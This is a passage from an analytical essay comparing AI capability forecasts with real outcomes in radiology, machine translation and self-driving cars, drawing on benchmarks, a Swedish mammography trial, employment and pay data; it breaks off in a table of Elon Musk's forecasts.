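General-purpose models from the large AI companies can also read scans, although nobody built them to. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, tested five of them on 50 difficult cases. Two experienced radiologists chose the cases from colleagues' submissions, and each case had a single diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image alone. Readers earned one point for the exact diagnosis and half a point for a partly correct one. The team kept the cases private and repeated the test two months later, when Google released a new model. A larger second version followed in 2026.

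| Test | Radiologists | Trainees | Best general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cases, September 2025 | 83% | 45% | 30% (GPT-5) |
| Same cases, November 2025 | 83% | 45% | 51% (Gemini 3.0 Pro) |
| 200 cases, 2026, points out of 2,000 | 988.7 | not reported | 758 (Claude Fable 5) |

In November, one step of general progress took the best model past the trainees. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) report in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Gemini averaged 57% over three runs when given more time to reason. It correctly diagnosed a case of acute appendicitis that GPT-5 had mistaken for a bowel folded into itself.

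The points in the last row depend on confidence as well as accuracy. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a correct diagnosis given with high confidence earns full points, an equally confident error loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. Each of the 200 cases is worth up to 10 points, for a maximum of 2,000. A model that answers every case with full confidence and gets 120 right gains 1,200 points and loses 800, for a total of 400. If it had said "I don't know" on 40 of the 80 cases it got wrong, it would have scored 800 with the same number of correct diagnoses.

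The strongest general models had almost matched the radiologists' raw accuracy. Much of the remaining gap was in choosing which cases to leave to someone else. That is a shortfall in capability, since a hospital can't let a system work alone if its confident answers are often wrong. The gap may already have narrowed, because GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, the OpenAI model near the top of the ranking, is a generation older than the GPT-6 models.

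General models did better on another test. According to Morton's *LLMs show improvement over a year on RSNA Case of the Day*, researchers reported in August 2025, a month before the first RadLE results, that the best general model matched expert radiologists on the Radiological Society of North America's "Case of the Day" quiz. The quiz cases may be easier than RadLE's, and some may have been in the models' training data. As in translation, the date at which machines matched experts depends on the test.

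Both tests also leave out part of the job, since selecting the right slice out of hundreds is much of a radiologist's work. Wu (2026), in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, gave ten models each patient's history, then added a few key images that a radiologist had picked out. The images improved every model's score, by between 20% and 139%. When the models received whole scans instead, the scores of all eight that could process them at the main setting fell, by between 5% and 31%. *ABRA* (2026) points to the same weakness in AI agents that operate a radiologist's workstation. The agents did worse when they had to examine the images themselves than when a simulated detector told them what was there, which suggests that interpreting the images is a bigger obstacle than operating the software.

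### Specialised developers' results

In the second RadLE, models trained specifically for medicine did worse than the leading general ones. They tried to answer nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. Companies that sell specialised systems report the opposite. In its *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), harrison.ai says its radiology model is the only one it tested that meets the pass standard of a simulated British radiology exam. Part of its evidence comes from RadBench, a test of 105 X-ray cases that the company developed, with some cases taken from a public teaching atlas. Claude Opus 4.7 came last on one of the report's measures, with 31.9%, but the company concedes that this may be because the model's answers did not follow the expected format.

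Another vendor, Aidoc, reports on radiologists who start from a draft written by its First Read system. In a preliminary study of more than 20,000 cases, reviewers who did not know which reports had used the system found significant discrepancies in 2.4% of CT reports with it and 4.4% without it. For chest X-rays, the rates were 3.3% and 4.8%. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) describes the product as investigational. Even if these figures hold up, they measure how well radiologists work with the system, not how well it reads scans alone.

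Academic evidence gives the specialists some support. *Hospital-Trained AI Outperforms GPT-5 At Reading Brain Scans* (Sidharthan, 2026) describes NeuroVFM, which its developers trained on a hospital system's own scans and still need to validate more widely at other hospitals. NeuroVFM and RADAR each learned from a large archive of one kind of scan and did well on that kind, whereas the medical models in RadLE were tested on rare conditions across X-ray, CT and MRI. Li and colleagues similarly found that specialised training in finance helped most when the test resembled the training data.

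Hinton's capability forecast was therefore wrong at five years and close to right at ten, if he meant reading images in areas where developers had large archives. If he meant that one system would read any scan better than a radiologist, nobody has yet demonstrated such a system.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence comes from breast screening, where researchers were able to run a randomised trial. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) assigned 105,934 Swedish women either to the usual process, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to a process with AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which was used to choose whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

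Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it. Both groups had correct all-clears for 98.5% of women without cancer. The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screen and before the next one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the range of plausible values runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its aim of showing that AI was not much worse on this outcome, but it could not show that AI was better.

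The AI group also needed 44% less reading, according to ecancer's report on the 2023 interim results. Each mammogram normally gets two readings, so the reduction is half the share of mammograms that get only one. A 44% reduction therefore means that about 88% of mammograms had a single reader. This method can never cut reading by more than half, because a radiologist still reads every mammogram.

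The trial does not show that a machine alone reads better than a radiologist. Closer evidence comes from Britain, where *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's system on 115,973 old mammograms. The AI alone caught 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, but raised slightly more false alarms. Both figures are lower than the Swedish ones, probably because the 39-month follow-up included cancers that appeared much later. When the researchers then ran the system at 12 sites, they had to reset the score at which it raised an alarm because the new images differed enough from the old ones. Every clinic that installs such a system may have to do this, which delays use even where the AI ranks images well.

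### American radiologists ten years on

Matching experts at reading scans does not seem to have been enough for AI to shrink the radiology profession so far. The number of radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, according to the economist Christoph Herpfer, whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. In May 2026 a recruiting platform counted 7,469 job postings, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days.

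The number of radiologists alone is weak evidence of demand, because the number of training places limits it. American programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025. Rising pay and unfilled posts are better evidence, and they show that hospitals wanted more radiologists than they could find.

Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists looks worse than his capability forecast. Training takes five or six years, so if programmes had stopped admitting people in 2017, the first missing class would have finished in 2022 or 2023. At roughly 1,000 places a year, the country would now have 4,000 to 5,000 fewer radiologists. Students who ignored the advice have been working for a few years at high pay. They still have decades of their careers ahead, so the advice could look better by the 2040s, but Hinton based it on a forecast for the next ten years at most.

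Demand held up partly because reading scans is only part of the job. Mousa puts diagnosis at about a third of radiologists' time. They spend more time supervising examinations, discussing results with other doctors, teaching, and checking whether a scan is the right one to order. Caseloads also rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, as the population aged and more Americans had insurance, and partly because AI tools made scans quicker and cheaper.

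As a rough calculation from these figures, suppose a hospital group has 100 radiologists who spend a third of their time reading scans, that the number of scans increases by 25%, and that their other work grows in proportion.

| What AI does | Radiologists needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 125 |
| Cuts reading time by 30.7%, as RADAR did in its reader test | 112 |
| Does all the reading | 83 |

The number of jobs still grows, though more slowly, if AI only helps with reading, but it falls if AI takes over reading entirely. This result depends heavily on reading's one-third share of the work. For doctors who do little except read, the 30.7% saving would outweigh the extra scans and reduce the number needed to 87.

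### Approval, signature and payment

Regulations determine whether AI may help radiologists read scans or replace them. Regulators have approved many tools that help. By 2023, China had approved 59 AI devices in its highest risk class, and *Artificial intelligence in Chinese healthcare* reports that 67% of them, or about 40, were for imaging. The approval process can still slow improvement. Mousa writes that American developers who retrain an approved model must seek approval again, which matters most when models improve every few months.

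Payment is a higher barrier. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. A hospital that let software read alone would lose that income, however accurate the software was. It is also unclear who would be responsible for a missed diagnosis. Mousa notes that malpractice insurers hesitate to cover automated diagnosis because one fault could affect many patients.

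These rules make the employment of American radiologists a poor test of what AI can do. Even if a system had surpassed radiologists on every scan in 2021, Medicare's payment rule would have protected most of their jobs. But for most of the decade, no product could have replaced a hospital radiologist's reading, so the rule prevented few job losses.

### A company that cut its radiologists

iKang, a Chinese company that runs more than 150 check-up clinics, used AI that only helps with reading and still cut its radiologists from about 400 to 160. Gong, Li and Liu (2026), in *AI Didn’t Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One*, describe how. Two or three radiologists used to work at each clinic, reading the chest scans and other images of people who came for annual check-ups. iKang began testing AI in 2021 and extended it to every clinic in 2025. The software now reads each image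 first and marks suspicious areas, and a radiologist then reads the whole image and decides.

The company estimates that this halved reading time. Radiologists no longer had to work where the scans were taken, so iKang moved most of the reading to 16 regional centres and kept mainly its more experienced staff, on higher pay. Some clinics kept a radiologist on site because local rules required it. Volume stayed at about 8 million images a year, so each radiologist went from reading 20,000 a year to 50,000.

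Halving the reading time would explain a fall from 400 to 200 jobs if the readers did little else. The last 40 jobs must have been lost for other reasons, such as evening out the work between busy and quiet clinics, choosing faster readers and paying bonuses for extra reading. Gong and colleagues argue that the time saved by AI made the regional centres possible. But a company could have sent scans to regional centres without AI, there is no comparison group to show how many jobs that alone would have saved, and the figures come from iKang itself.

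The case still counts against a simple version of the deployment view, in which AI replaces radiologists only once it is approved to work without a doctor. A doctor read every image at iKang, and the company still cut 60% of the jobs. Several conditions made this easier than in an American hospital. Most patients came through employers who bought annual check-ups, so faster reading didn't bring in many more scans. iKang also paid for both the reading and the first specialist visit after an alarm, so it gained directly from cheaper and more accurate work. The cuts are compatible with a national shortage of radiologists. *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout* reports that imaging data in China grows 7.5 times as fast as the number of radiologists, so those who left may have found hospital jobs.

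### A mammogram that no radiologist reads

European regulators now allow Vara's AI to report some screening mammograms as normal on its own, a step the Swedish trial did not take. Vara, a Berlin company, announced the European certificate on 2 September 2026 and describes it as the first of its kind in the world. It covers only examinations that the system classes as clearly normal. At least one radiologist reads each of the others, and the company monitors each site's threshold and performance, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*.

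Vara's AI had earlier won European approval to act as an independent second reader, based on a study across Germany's national screening programme. The company says that the whole path took ten years, and that when it began, people in the field already expected AI to report some normal mammograms alone. But nobody knew then whether AI could do so safely, so much of the delay went into gathering evidence, as with the prescribing pilots in Utah.

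Letting AI clear mammograms alone could reduce radiologists' readings more than the Swedish method. According to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, European programmes read every mammogram twice, and Vara estimates that about 97% are normal. For 1,000 women, double reading takes 2,000 readings, and the Swedish method would take about 1,120. If AI cleared 600 women alone and one radiologist read the other 400, there would be 400. The AI could not safely clear all 970 normal mammograms, because some cancers look normal and no person would check its mistakes.

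Even this would change employment less than one might expect from the percentages. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) explains that Norway's programme invites 680,000 women every two years and that about three quarters attend. With two readings per examination, that makes about 510,000 readings a year. Assuming one minute per reading, and leaving out the meetings where readers settle disagreements, they would take 8,500 hours, the work of about five full-time radiologists. Screening is a good place to prove that AI can work alone, but most radiologists work in hospitals.

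### How much of the miss was capability

Up to 2021, the forecasting error came almost entirely from AI's limited capability. The products of that time looked for single findings, and two years later a group of commercial systems still performed worse than radiologists on common images. Deployment explains more of the delay after that in screening and check-ups. iKang took four years to go from a trial to all its clinics. In Sweden, radiologists began testing AI on screened women in 2021, and regions were adopting it by early 2026. Yet Kristina Lång, who led the trial, said in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* that the practical step is only to connect the software to existing computer systems.

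In hospitals, the limits of AI capability still explain most of the gap between forecast and outcome. RADAR appeared only in September 2026 and covers one region of the body, and general models do worse on whole scans than on selected images. The claim about jobs also rested on the mistaken assumption that reading scans is a radiologist's whole job, which neither better AI nor faster approval would have corrected. From now on, payment and liability rules will probably explain a growing share of any delay, because there will be more capable AI whose use they can delay.

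Two kinds of evidence would test this judgement. One is a trial in which AI alone and the radiologists on duty both read every scan that arrives at an emergency department, and their readings are judged against later diagnoses. If the AI matched the radiologists, a gap in capability would no longer explain why hospitals still use radiologists to read scans. The other would come from letting some American hospitals bill Medicare for readings done without a physician. If those hospitals still used physicians for every scan, the payment rule would not have been the main obstacle.

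AI may affect junior radiologists before it affects total employment. iKang kept its senior radiologists and cut those with less experience. Xiao Wenbo, who heads radiology at the Hangzhou hospital that helped develop RADAR, says her young doctors write reports close to the standard of senior ones with AI, but fall back to their own level without it. She wants them to read each scan before they see the AI's answer, so that they keep learning. Hospitals that care less about training could hire fewer beginners even while the total number of radiologists rises, so a forecaster should watch first jobs and training places, which in the United States were still at a record in 2025.

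## Translation and what happens when barriers to use are low

An American hospital that let software read scans alone would lose its Medicare payment for them, but a company that wants its product manual in Polish can use a machine translation without asking anybody. Some texts, such as sworn translations for courts, need a human translator, but for most texts the buyer alone decides how many mistakes are acceptable, and switching to machine translation takes minutes. If barriers to use are the main reason AI has changed employment in radiology so little, its effects on translators should have come soon after its translations improved.

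### Forecasts since 1954

On 7 January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer in New York that translated Russian sentences into English. The program had a 250-word vocabulary and six grammar rules, and the researchers had chosen sentences it could handle. Leon Dostert, the Georgetown linguist behind the project, said that within five years, perhaps three, machines might well be translating between several languages in important fields, but no such system existed by 1959.

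The demonstration used only 250 carefully chosen words, so it largely avoided ambiguity, which grows very quickly with vocabulary and sentence length. If every word in an eight-word sentence has two possible meanings, the sentence has 2⁸ = 256 combinations of meanings, and a 20-word sentence has about a million. People discard nearly all of these without noticing.

The American agencies that funded machine translation research asked a committee, ALPAC, to review it. In 1966 the committee concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It found machine translation slower, less accurate and twice as expensive as human translation, and it saw no shortage of translators. American funding largely stopped for more than a decade. ALPAC's forecast held for a long time for general text but was wrong within about ten years for narrow uses. By 1977 a Canadian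 system was translating weather bulletins from English into French, and the European Commission had bought a general system for its own staff.

The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers asked only when machines would translate as well as an untrained bilingual, and the median forecasts were 2023 and 2024. A month before OpenAI released GPT-4, Levermore judged that machines had not reached that level. By the next year, machine translations were beating professional ones in some language pairs, and Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues write in *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026) that researchers sometimes claim parity with laypeople in widely used languages. Nobody has thoroughly checked the full range of texts, but the survey's forecasts were probably right to within a year or two.

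In 2018, Microsoft researchers reported that their system had reached parity with professional translators on Chinese news translated into English. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the average scores that raters gave to the machine and to the human translators. Unlike a forecast, this claim could be checked immediately. Critics objected that the raters were not experts and judged sentences in isolation. Antonio Toral and colleagues also pointed out that about half of the Chinese test sentences had been translated from English, so the machine was translating them back. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing and to keep some of its source's structure, which makes this easier. The organisers of the annual WMT competition now use only texts originally written in the source language, and Kocmi and colleagues cite Toral's work as a reason.

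### From translation to other fields and back

The network design behind today's general-purpose models came from work on translation. Before 2017 the best translation systems were recurrent networks, which processed a sentence one word at a time and carried a running summary forward. In 2014 researchers in Montreal added attention, which let the system look back at every word of the source while it produced each word of the translation. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by a team mostly at Google, introduced the transformer, which kept attention and dropped the recurrent part. Because the transformer didn't have to finish one word before starting the next, it could train on many words in parallel. It beat the best earlier result on English-to-German translation with a small fraction of the training compute.

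For each word, the attention network computes three lists of numbers. The query represents the information relevant to that word in the rest of the text, the key represents the information the word can provide, and the value holds the content that is passed on. The network multiplies one word's query by another word's key, number by number, adds up the products and divides the sum by the square root of the key's length. It then turns these scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average the values.

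To translate "The lorry could not pass under the bridge because it was too low" into German, a system has to work out whether "it" means the lorry or the bridge, because the German word for "lorry" is masculine and the word for "bridge" is feminine. If the query for "it" scores 1 against "lorry" and 3 against "bridge", and the other words hardly matter, the attention weights are e¹/(e¹ + e³) = 0.12 and 0.88. The network's representation of "it" then comes mostly from "bridge", so the system chooses the feminine pronoun.

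Nothing in this calculation is specific to translation. A model that predicts the next word of an English story also has to work out what "it" refers to. OpenAI's first GPT model and Google's BERT, both from 2018, used the transformer design, which researchers later applied to images and other kinds of data.

General models were then applied back to translation, where they had advantages that dedicated systems lacked. A dedicated system learns mainly from pairs of sentences that mean the same thing in two languages, and such pairs are scarce for many languages. A general model also learns from untranslated text. It can process a whole document at once, which lets it keep a product's name the same throughout. Inconsistent naming was one of the weaknesses that critics had found in the 2018 system. A general model can also follow instructions, such as a request for a formal tone.

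### The yearly competition from 2023 to 2026

The titles of the WMT organisers' reports reflect the shift from dedicated translation systems to general models. The 2023 report was titled "LLMs are here but not quite there yet". Most teams that year still trained dedicated translation networks, and GPT-4, which the organisers had added for comparison, was among the strongest systems in many language pairs but did not lead in all of them. In the 2024 title, the organisers wrote that the era of large language models had arrived, although translation was "not solved yet". That year Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general model that nobody had entered as a translation system, won nine of the 11 language pairs.

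By 2025 most entries were based on language models, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than every other system in 14 of the 15 language pairs that people judged. Konstantin Dranch, one of the organisers, reports in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (2025) that the established online translators Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex scored below large language models on every task. Kocmi and colleagues found speech the hardest kind of text to translate and literature the easiest, but the English literary text was an amateur story from a fan-fiction site, so the result is weak evidence about novels.

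The 2026 rules moved the test further towards the strengths of general models. WMT (2026) required systems to follow a glossary, keep a set tone or return output in a valid computer format, and counted a failure to follow instructions as a translation error. Older translation engines could not take such instructions. Some of their decline therefore reflects a broader definition of translation, one closer to what customers want.

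In 2026, people judged all the main entries by marking the errors in each passage and scoring it out of 100. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recomputed the results for 44 systems in 16 language pairs, and human translators working from scratch came first. However, human translations existed for only six of the pairs, so the translators' average comes from different texts than the machines' averages.

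Kanojia and colleagues entered their own set of translations, which allows a fairer comparison because it covers all 16 pairs. They had seven models translate every document and used automatic scores to pick one version of each. On passages that both had translated, their set scored 5.7 points below the translators who worked from scratch. In the six pairs with human translations, it scored about 5.3 points below the average of six of the strongest machine entries, weighting each pair by its number of passages. The strongest machines and the human translators were therefore roughly level. If each document counts equally, so that a short video clip weighs as much as a long article, the translators come out about 2.5 points ahead. Both results are rough because the two comparisons do not use exactly the same passages.

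Gaps of this size are close to the smallest the raters can detect. *Hy-MT3* reports that when Tencent's team had ten professional annotators score the same translations, the scores for a single translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. If two systems each receive one rating on each of 100 passages, that disagreement alone gives the difference between their averages a standard error of 15.6 × √2 / √100 = 2.2 points, so a gap of less than about 4.3 points could be chance. With 2,000 passages, the threshold falls to about 1 point. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) found that human annotators also often disagree about where the errors are, and that language models used as judges are particularly weak at spotting minor errors, which matter most when the best systems are close.

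Automatic judges can even reverse human preferences. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a judge that ranked people's corrections of machine drafts first, with an average rank of 1.3, and translations from scratch at 13.3. Human raters preferred the translations from scratch. A likely reason is that corrected drafts stay close to the structure of the source, which makes them easier for a language model to check, while translators working from scratch take more freedom.

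### Where dedicated systems still do well

Specialisation has survived mainly as an addition to general models. *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026) describes a translation system built from a fairly small general language model with 14 billion parameters. Its developers trained it further on translation and then used distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a stronger one. In the human scores that Kanojia and colleagues analysed, Lumen beat their own set by about 6.6 points on average. Two leading general models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, beat the same set by 6.8 and 4.3 points.

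Tencent's new translation models also take less computation to run. The smallest has 1.8 billion parameters, few enough for an ordinary laptop, and averages 75 points across the team's general benchmarks, compared with 71 for Microsoft's commercial service. General models do better when allowed to reason at length before answering, but some then use more than 30 times the computation of Tencent's best model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the highest score in that comparison, 94, but it was also one of the two automatic judges, so its lead is somewhat suspect.

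Even older dedicated translation systems can compete with small general models. *Evaluating Prompt Scope and Demonstration Similarity in Local LLM Machine Translation* (Arcan, 2026) tested three language models that run on a home computer, translating from English into nine European languages. The dedicated systems scored higher on character overlap with a professional translation in all five Romance languages, by 58.2 to 53.3 in Romanian but only by 53.0 to 52.6 in Spanish. But on a learned measure designed to predict human ratings, the largest of the three models beat them in French and Spanish when Arcan asked it for all five languages at once. The models were also a generation or more behind the best small models of 2026.

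Languages with little text online remain difficult for many systems. When Kanojia and colleagues picked the version with the best automatic scores, 54 of 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh came out in another language, nearly all in Russian. Of 198 meant to be in Belarusian, 50 were in Ukrainian and 13 in Russian. Fluent writing scored well even when it was in the wrong language. A developer who used those scores to train or choose a system would have ended up with one that was worse for Kazakh readers despite its higher scores.

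Machine translation has gaps in popular languages too, but they are harder to find. Zouhar and colleagues asked volunteers for inputs that leading systems fail on and collected 3,456 of them in 109 languages. One is a sentence about two new nurses who share the men's 100-metre world record. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated "nurses" into Czech with a word for female nurses, although only men can hold that record. Because the collection consists of failures, it doesn't measure how often a typical user meets one. It does help explain why the public still considers machine translation unreliable even though systems score near the maximum on ordinary tests, since a single bad mistake can be enough to lose a reader's trust.

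### Employment

Machine translation began to affect translators long before it could match any of them. According to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, the number of interpreters and translators in the United States rose steeply until about 2010, then grew very slowly as Google Translate spread. The number has fallen in the past five years, and as a share of all American employment it is now almost 20% below its peak. These figures exclude freelancers, who have less protection and have probably lost more.

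A slowdown that coincides with a new tool may have another cause, such as a fall in immigration or trade. *Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) therefore compares places. The full study divides the United States into 695 local labour markets and tests whether translator employment did worse after 2010 where people used Google Translate more.

A simple comparison could still mislead, because an area that attracts many newcomers may need more translators and also use the app more, which would hide any harm. The two economists therefore used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects how much people use the app and affects translators' jobs only through that use. They also ran placebo tests, which look for the same "effect" where there should be none. The negative relationship remained. They estimate that each extra percentage point of use cut the growth of translator employment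 by about 0.7 points, and that the country would otherwise have added roughly 28,000 more translator jobs by 2023. Demand for employees who speak foreign languages also fell for all five languages they examined.

The estimate mostly concerns jobs that employers never created, which are easy to overlook because nobody is laid off. It also mostly covers the years before general language models. The OECD's *Not lost in translation*, which tracks online vacancies for language professionals in ten countries, has the same limit because its data end in 2019. The best indicator for the later period is the number of new translation projects on large freelance platforms. It fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, according to the Financial Times, citing data from the Oxford Internet Institute. Some clients may have moved their projects elsewhere, but there is no obvious reason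 for half of them to have done so at that time.

Total translation has meanwhile grown enormously. In 2016 Google reported that its service was handling more than 100 billion words a day. Translating that much would take 40 million people working full time at 2,500 words a day, a common pace for a professional. Cheaper cloth kept weavers employed in the 19th century because each extra yard still took some of a weaver's time, but nearly all the extra translation takes no human time.

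The number of translators that customers need is proportional to the number of words they buy, the share of those words that a person handles, and the time each of those words takes. Suppose, as an invented example, that companies order twice as much translation, that correcting a machine's draft takes half as long as translating, and that a person sees 80% of the words instead of all of them. Customers then need 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8 times as many translators, a fall of a fifth. If people handle 40% of the words, only 40% of the jobs remain, even though the volume has doubled. This share is therefore the main figure to track, and the Financial Times reports that more companies are starting to drop the human check altogether.

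The competition results give these companies some support. Among the 44 entries in 2026, machine translations corrected by people ranked eighth when every passage counted equally, below six machine systems with no human correction, and second when every document counted equally. The people correcting may have started from weaker drafts than the top systems produce, but these results give buyers reason to ask what the correction adds.

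### Pay

Pay fell further and faster than employment, at least among freelancers. A translator of television subtitles into Czech told the Financial Times that one large agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to having translators correct machine drafts. To earn the same per hour, the translator would have to work 3.3 times as fast. Another translator, who works on legal, financial and academic texts, reported that agencies had cut rates per word by about half, which would mean working twice as fast for the same hourly pay.

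Whether translators can work that much faster depends on how carefully they check the drafts. Careful checking means reading the source and the draft side by side, which a translator in Taiwan described as two or three times harder than translating, for half the money. A physicist who tried correcting machine drafts for ALPAC's report complained in 1966 that it took at least as long as translating from the start. The drafts are much better now, but as they improve, the remaining errors become harder to notice because the text around them is fluent.

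These are a few people's accounts, and translators who are angry about their rates are probably more willing to talk to a journalist. But national figures also show that American translators' pay relative to the average worker's has fallen since peaking around 2010, and their typical wage is now consistently below the average for the first time.

### The work itself

The job has also changed for translators who have kept it. Bowker and Rodrigues (2026) surveyed members of Quebec's professional association in late 2025 for *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*. Respondents often reported losing work, having clients insist on AI tools, and spending more time correcting machine output and less time translating from scratch. Even so, the most common response to AI was mixed feelings (44%), and more respondents were positive than negative. Of the 197 who answered a question about leaving the profession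 because of AI, 29.4% were considering it and 17.8% were undecided.

Only 175 of about 2,750 members completed the questionnaire, which took most people more than half an hour. Translators with strong feelings may have been more likely to finish it, and those who had already left the profession were no longer on the mailing list. Competing with machines is also unusually hard in the province, because nearly all of its translators work between English and French, two of the languages that AI handles best.

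Quebec reserves the title of certified translator for members who qualify, and 92% of respondents held it. Clients have still insisted on AI, because they may buy a translation from anyone or use a machine. Medicare's rule for scans, by contrast, ties payment to a physician's reading, so it protects the task as well as the title.

Correcting drafts seems to favour different people than translating did. Many experienced translators told the Financial Times that they refuse such work and that less experienced people are taking it. AI had the opposite effect at iKang, the chain of Chinese check-up clinics, where the senior radiologists stayed. A plausible reason is that mistakes cost iKang more. It paid for the specialist visit after a false alarm, so it gained from accurate readers, whereas a subtitling agency loses little from a badly translated joke.

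For specialised texts, knowledge of the subject may matter as much as skill with language. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, had two groups correct French machine translations of English research abstracts about language technology. One group were experts in that field, many working on their own abstracts, and the others were translators, linguists and translation students. The results differed significantly in terminology and fluency. On the 24 abstracts both groups corrected, the experts' versions were about 12% longer than the machine's and the translators' about 1% longer, so the experts apparently rewrote much more. The translators' group had only four people, so the experiment can't show which kind of corrector is better in general.

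### Forecasts in a field without many barriers

Low barriers to use did not make forecasts of capability more accurate. Dostert's forecast was decades too early, ALPAC was too pessimistic about narrow uses, and the 2016 survey's date was about right. Hinton's forecast about reading scans was a few years early, which is no worse than the translation forecasts as a group. This is expected because barriers delay only the use of a system.

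A forecaster who assumed in 2016 that machines would soon match experts and that jobs would therefore shrink would have been wrong about American radiologists but right about the direction of employment for translators. Forecasters who ignored machine translation also did badly. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that employment of interpreters and translators would grow by 46% between 2012 and 2022, but actual growth fell far short. Frey and Osborne's 2013 model gave the occupation a 38% probability of automation, below their threshold for high risk, although the slowdown had already begun.

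Translator employment started to suffer around 2010, long before machines could match a bilingual amateur. Six years later, experts still thought that was seven or eight years away, so anyone who waited for parity before predicting harm to translators would have been more than a decade late. A free, mediocre tool was probably enough for the least demanding work, which had been a large part of the market. This counts against the deployment view as a general rule, because economic effects can come before human-level capability as well as after it. It is consistent with the narrower claim that the length of the delay depends on the barriers in each field.

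Translation combines low barriers to use with strong transfer, so it can't show the effect of either one alone. Predicting the next piece of text in many languages is closer to a translator's work than to almost any other job, so translators might have been affected early even with more protection. A better comparison would be work where AI is just as capable but the law requires a human signature, such as sworn translation within the same profession. If rates and volume for sworn translation have held up since 2022 while those for similar unsworn documents have fallen, the legal barrier explains the difference.

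People still do some translation because machines do it worse, including translation of languages with little text and of material whose meaning depends on pictures or sound. In 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.6 on text-only documents and 74.7 on those that came with video or screenshots. This part of the work will probably shrink as general models get better at using images and audio. Other work, such as translating contracts, court documents and instructions for medicines, stays with people because someone has to be accountable for it, and a better model does not remove that need.

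Human translators may also become scarce before machines can replace them. Almost half of the Quebec respondents had more than 20 years of experience, and only 2% had less than two. Of the 48 who could supervise a student placement, 23 were now less willing to do so or no longer willing. Fewer students are also enrolling in Canadian translation programmes. Buyers who need a human translator in the 2030s will depend on people who are deciding now whether the training is worthwhile.

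## Driving and whether reliability is a capability or a barrier

A customer can correct or put up with mistakes in a machine translation, but a passenger can't undo a crash. Human drivers also set a high standard, because they seldom fail in any given mile. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, gives the 2013 US rates as 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. That is one reported injury every 1.3 million miles. A driverless car that covers 100,000 miles without hurting anyone is impressive, but human drivers would cover the same distance without a reported injury about 93% of the time.

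For years, cars could drive themselves across a city, but not reliably enough for companies to remove the person behind the wheel. Forecasters who expected driverless cars by 2020 misjudged the technology if reliability is a capability. If reliability is instead a barrier to deploying a working technology, as approval and liability are, they misjudged only deployment.

Whether reliability is a capability or a barrier depends on how one describes the task. Google's test cars could drive across town by 2010 with occasional help. But passengers pay to cross town at least as safely as they would with a human driver, and a car that crashes more often than people do can't do that. Reliability is therefore part of the capability, while the time it takes to show that a car is reliable is a barrier to deployment.

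### Forecasts in both directions

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers would take over tasks whose rules people can write down. Their example of a task that would be hard to automate was a left turn across oncoming traffic. The driver has to judge the speed of approaching cars, watch for pedestrians and guess what is behind a parked truck, and Levy and Murnane found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules for all this. A desert race held that year by DARPA, the American military's research agency, seemed to support them, as the best driverless vehicle covered less than 8 of about 140 miles.

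A year later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. Google started its self-driving project in 2009, and its engineers avoided part of the problem with laser sensors and detailed maps, and later with neural networks that learned from examples what nobody could write down as rules. Levy and Murnane had correctly described the limits of one method, but they assumed that later machines would use the same method. Frey and Osborne made the same mistake in 2013 when they expected creative work to resist automation.

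By the mid-2010s, forecasts had become too optimistic. Ford said in 2016 that by 2021 it would have cars without steering wheels or pedals in a ride-hailing service. General Motors aimed for driverless taxis in dense cities in 2019, and BMW for a highly automated car in 2021. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint self-driving company, Argo AI, in 2022. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise opened a driverless taxi service in San Francisco, but suspended it in late 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit. General Motors shut Cruise down in December 2024.

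Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, gave new dates almost every year.

| Year of forecast | What Musk predicted | Wait |
|---|---|---|
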